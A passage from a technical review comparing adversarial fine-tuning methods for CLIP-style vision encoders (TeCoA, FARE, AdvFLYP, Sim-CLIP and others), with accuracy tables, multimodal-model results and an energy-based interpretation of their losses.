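Schlarmann and colleagues compared TeCoA and FARE on the same encoder, a large vision transformer (ViT-L/14), with the same ImageNet pictures. They trained each at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 and tested it with the first two attacks of AutoAttack. The "other" columns are averages over 13 datasets that played no part in the fine-tuning:

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | Other, clean | Other, 2/255 | Other, 4/255 |
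|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. When trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255, it even beats the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at the same training budget. FARE's robust accuracy on those datasets is higher than TeCoA's in two of the four comparisons, about equal in one and 6.5 points lower in the last.

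Comparing encoders with similar clean accuracy is more informative. FARE trained at 4/255 and TeCoA trained at 2/255 have nearly the same clean accuracy on the other datasets, 61.1% and 60.0%. FARE's robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher against attacks at 2/255 and 5.4 points higher at 4/255. FARE seems to need larger perturbations in training than TeCoA to reach the same robustness, but it loses so little clean accuracy that it can be trained with them and still match TeCoA's clean accuracy.

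FARE also did better than TeCoA on tasks without classes. Schlarmann and colleagues tested both encoders with LLaVA and averaged two captioning scores and two question-answering accuracies. With both encoders trained at 4/255, FARE averaged 65.0 on clean pictures and TeCoA 55.2. Under attack at the same budget, the averages were 26.3 and 24.0. FARE's advantage under attack came from captioning and from questions about text in pictures. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, TeCoA was slightly ahead under that attack, with 31.7% against 30.5%.

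TeCoA and FARE both stopped a more dangerous attack, in which an almost invisible change to an image makes LLaVA print a sentence chosen by the attacker. A 10,000-step attack at 4/255 succeeded on all 150 attempts with the original CLIP and on none with the encoders trained at 4/255. However, with TeCoA, LLaVA described more objects that were not there than it did with FARE or the original CLIP. On a test of such errors, where higher is better, LLaVA scored 84.5 with CLIP, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA.

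### Captions in place of class names

Xing and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, and added AdvFLYP. They trained with two PGD steps at 1/255. The results are averages over 14 datasets, not including ImageNet, and the attack is AutoAttack:

| Fine-tuning | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.03% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% | 3.42% | 0.14% |
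| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% | 17.00% | 2.26% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 34.94% | 19.01% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP, regularised | 55.84% | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

PMG-AFT is TeCoA with an added penalty that keeps the predictions close to those of the original CLIP.

Here FARE is eleven points less robust than TeCoA at 1/255 but keeps eight points more clean accuracy. The two encoders balance robustness and accuracy differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier one. Training FARE at a larger perturbation budget might have brought it closer to TeCoA on both measures, as it did for Schlarmann and colleagues. The training recipe may also matter. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that TeCoA's original recipe also used two PGD steps at 1/255, and that the ten-step recipe of Schlarmann and colleagues works better. FARE may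 depend more than TeCoA on a strong attack, but nobody has tested this on the smaller encoder.

AdvFLYP leads TeCoA by 2.8 points at 1/255 without regularisation and by 5.6 points with it. At 4/255 the attack succeeds against every encoder in the table on at least 95% of images, so the differences there matter little in practice.

AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in both its loss and its data. Xing and colleagues separated the two effects in a pair of experiments. In the first, they used CLIP's contrastive loss on ImageNet, with phrases made from class names. Robust accuracy was 31.23%, slightly below TeCoA's 32.17%. One likely reason is that two images of the same class in a batch have the same phrase, but the loss treats each as a negative for the other. This is the false-negative problem of contrastive learning, occurring here in a labelled dataset.

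In the second experiment, a language model wrote a description of every ImageNet picture, and the encoder was trained on the pictures and descriptions with the contrastive loss and both regularisers. Robust accuracy rose to 36.93%, compared with 33.89% for PMG-AFT on the same pictures with class names and 37.74% for regularised AdvFLYP on web data. About four-fifths of AdvFLYP's lead over PMG-AFT therefore appeared without web pictures. The extra regulariser is unlikely to explain this, since it added nothing when Xing and colleagues tried it on PMG-AFT. Changing the form of the loss did not help by itself, but richer text helped, at least in combination with that loss.

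The labels still helped on ImageNet, the dataset they came from. PMG-AFT had a robust accuracy of 37.17% there, compared with 34.34% for the version with written descriptions and 29.47% for AdvFLYP.

AdvFLYP's two regularisers combine ideas from the other methods. One matches the predictions for an attacked image to the original CLIP's predictions and to the current model's predictions for the clean image. The other matches features in the same way. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) classifies FARE as preserving features, PMG-AFT as preserving predictions and AdvFLYP as preserving both. In tests by Xing and colleagues, matching predictions raised robust accuracy from 34.94% to 37.40%, and matching features raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50%. FARE's high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy in the table are consistent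 with this classification.

More web images also improved both clean and robust accuracy. Batches smaller than 256 gave poor results, as expected if the encoder needs enough negatives. Larger batches improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Xing and colleagues suggest that two PGD steps are too few to find a good joint attack on so many images.

TGA-ZSR, which guides the encoder's attention with class names, shows how a weak test can overstate robustness. In experiments comparing it with AdvFLYP, its average accuracy was 37.93% under ten-step PGD, higher than that of AdvFLYP without regularisation, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack.

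### Robust encoders in multimodal models

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested FARE and Sim-CLIP in LLaVA under the same conditions. They retrained both encoders at 4/255 for larger pictures and attacked the whole system, including the language model. Their strongest attack, which they call an ensemble, uses several correct answers in turn and repeats the search at higher numerical precision on pictures where it has not yet succeeded. The captioning columns show CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100, averaged over two datasets. The question columns are averages over four datasets.

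| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255, ensemble | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

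FARE scored higher than Sim-CLIP on every average in the new study, though Sim-CLIP did better on two of the four question sets under the strongest attack. Hossain and Imteaj had reported the opposite for LLaVA, with COCO captioning scores of 90.3 for Sim-CLIP and 83.5 for FARE at 4/255. Their attack may have been too weak to settle the question, since Schlarmann and colleagues had measured a score of 40.9 for the same FARE encoder at the same budget.

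AdvXLCLIP-L was trained adversarially on web images and captions from the start, rather than fine-tuned from CLIP. It is the same size as the CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders, but its captioning score under the strongest attack is three times FARE's. Malik and colleagues attribute the limits of FARE and Sim-CLIP to the need to stay compatible with CLIP's features. That may explain part of the gap, but AdvXLCLIP-L also had far more adversarial training. Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA with the new encoders, whereas they describe FARE and Sim-CLIP as plug-in encoders, and this difference could account for some of the gap as well.

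Comparing two encoders from the same family gives better evidence about the effect of labels. AdvXL-H, a larger encoder, was trained adversarially first on web captions and then on ImageNet labels, while AdvXLCLIP-H was trained only on the captions. The labelled stage lowered the average captioning score under the strongest attack from 44.2 to 32.9, and accuracy on questions about text in clean pictures from 42.3% to 21.0%. Further adversarial training with class labels thus made the encoder less robust and less useful in tasks without classes, much as TeCoA had done to CLIP.

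Malik and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA more robust by adversarially training the projection layer and the language model behind the encoder. With the original CLIP encoder, the captioning score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and was zero under the strongest attack. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised the score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. Training the later layers can add some robustness, but apparently only if the encoder is already robust.

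### World models and other uses of pretrained encoders

Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, proved a similar point for robots. A world model predicts how a scene will change after each action, so a planner can try out actions in the model before the robot moves. An encoder turns a camera picture into features, and a predictor computes the next features from these and the action.

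Suppose an attacker alters a picture of one state so that the encoder gives it the features of another, and the same action has different results in the two states. The predictor then receives identical inputs for two cases with different correct answers, so it must be wrong about at least one, however it is trained. The theorem does not apply directly to LLaVA, but it describes what probably went wrong when Malik and colleagues trained the layers that follow a fragile encoder.

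Rathbun and colleagues adapted FARE to make the encoder robust, and report significant improvements on four families of world models. FARE suits this use because it trains the encoder to match its own original output on clean images, which requires no class names. TeCoA does require them, and a camera image of a robot arm has none, so someone would have to invent a set of classes that covers everything the planner must distinguish.

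*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) combines labelled and label-free training targets to defend against a weaker attacker, who has a copy of the public encoder but does not know the classifier built on it. The defence, ZePAD, fine-tunes two public encoders on attacked pictures. Its loss adds a classification term to a term that keeps the distances between attacked pictures similar to those between clean ones. A third encoder trains only on the user's clean pictures, and the system uses the branches' confidence to select between them.

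For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised average clean accuracy from 93.34% to 93.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.41% to 94.59% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The SVHN gain probably comes more from the added encoder, which has trained on house numbers, than from adversarial training. The name "zero-sacrifice" is accurate only on average, since four of the eleven encoders lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lei and colleagues report robustness gains of more than 70 points in some cases, but under attacks crafted against the public encoder. An attacker who knew about the three branches could also attack the confidence rule, so these gains are not comparable with the white-box results above.

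### How far the energy-based theory reaches

The contrastive energy-based model (CEM) assigns a pair $(u,v)$ a probability proportional to $\exp f(u,v)$. TeCoA is the supervised version of this model, with fixed text features in place of learned class vectors. If $v$ is instead a caption and $f$ is the cosine similarity of image and caption divided by the temperature, the derivation of adversarial InfoNCE also gives the first half of CLIP's loss on attacked images. The second half compares many images for one caption, as Liu and Abbeel's extra term compares many images for one class. This connection is inferred from the formulas. Xing and colleagues chose their loss because CLIP was trained with it, and did not derive it from a likelihood.

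FARE fits less well because it has no negatives. One can still let $v$ be the original features of the clean picture and set

$$f(u,v) = -\tfrac12\,\|\phi(u)-v\|_2^2 .$$

For a given picture $u$, this makes $v$ normally distributed around $\phi(u)$. The negative log-probability of $v$ is then half the squared distance plus a constant, so FARE also raises the probability of the right partner for an attacked picture. FARE needs no negatives because the sum over all possible $v$ does not depend on the weights, and the fixed target prevents collapse.

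But the part of the theory that went beyond this analogy no longer holds. The sum over $v$ is also the same for every picture, so the model assigns every picture the same probability, whether or not it looks real. The gradient that PGD and Langevin sampling were supposed to share is therefore zero, so a PGD attack on FARE cannot approximate sampling from this model.

Sim-CLIP is even harder to interpret as maximum likelihood because its target changes with the weights. Training can therefore make the target easier to predict as well as improve the prediction, and a constant encoder makes the target perfectly predictable. Maximum likelihood assumes that the data stay fixed, and doesn't explain why stopping the gradients should be enough to prevent this collapse.

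Masked-image training has neither classes nor pairs of views. It hides patches of a picture and trains a network to fill them in. (The Selfie task of 2020 also hid patches, but offered a list of candidates, so it was still classification.) If $M$ hides the patches and $h_\theta$ reconstructs the picture, an adversarial version solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| h_\theta\big(M(x+\delta)\big) - x \big\|_2^2 .$$

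MIMIR (Xu et al., 2023) pretrains a vision transformer to reconstruct a clean image from the visible patches of an attacked one. It also penalizes the mutual information between the attacked image and its features, to discourage the encoder from retaining the adversarial perturbation. Adversarial fine-tuning with labels follows, so the final classifier's robustness comes from both stages.

The calculation for FARE also applies here, with the clean pixels as $v$. All these losses except Sim-CLIP's can therefore count as the negative log-probability of a fixed target given an attacked image. But almost any prediction task fits this form, and it doesn't help in choosing between class names, captions, features and pixels as the target. That choice made a large difference in the experiments.

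FARE and TeCoA, robust encoders trained with different targets, have at least one behaviour in common. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, altered pictures to resemble a chosen class according to CLIP, FARE or TeCoA, and showed them to an ordinary supervised classifier that was not used in the attack. At budgets of 16/255 and 64/255, pictures made with FARE or TeCoA gave this classifier more evidence of the chosen class than pictures made with the original CLIP. No encoder's pictures gave as much, on average, as a half-and-half blend with a real picture of the class. At 4/255 there was almost no evidence with any encoder.

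The effect resembles robust classifiers' ability to generate pictures, which the energy-based account explained through a model of which pictures are probable. FARE shows the effect too, although its loss, as interpreted above, contains no such model. Zhu and colleagues' simpler explanation, that adversarial training smooths the network around real pictures, covers both encoders because it requires neither classes nor negatives. The effect was stronger in TeCoA, but the labels may not be the reason, because Yang and Zhou used a TeCoA encoder trained at 1/255 and a FARE encoder trained at 4/255.
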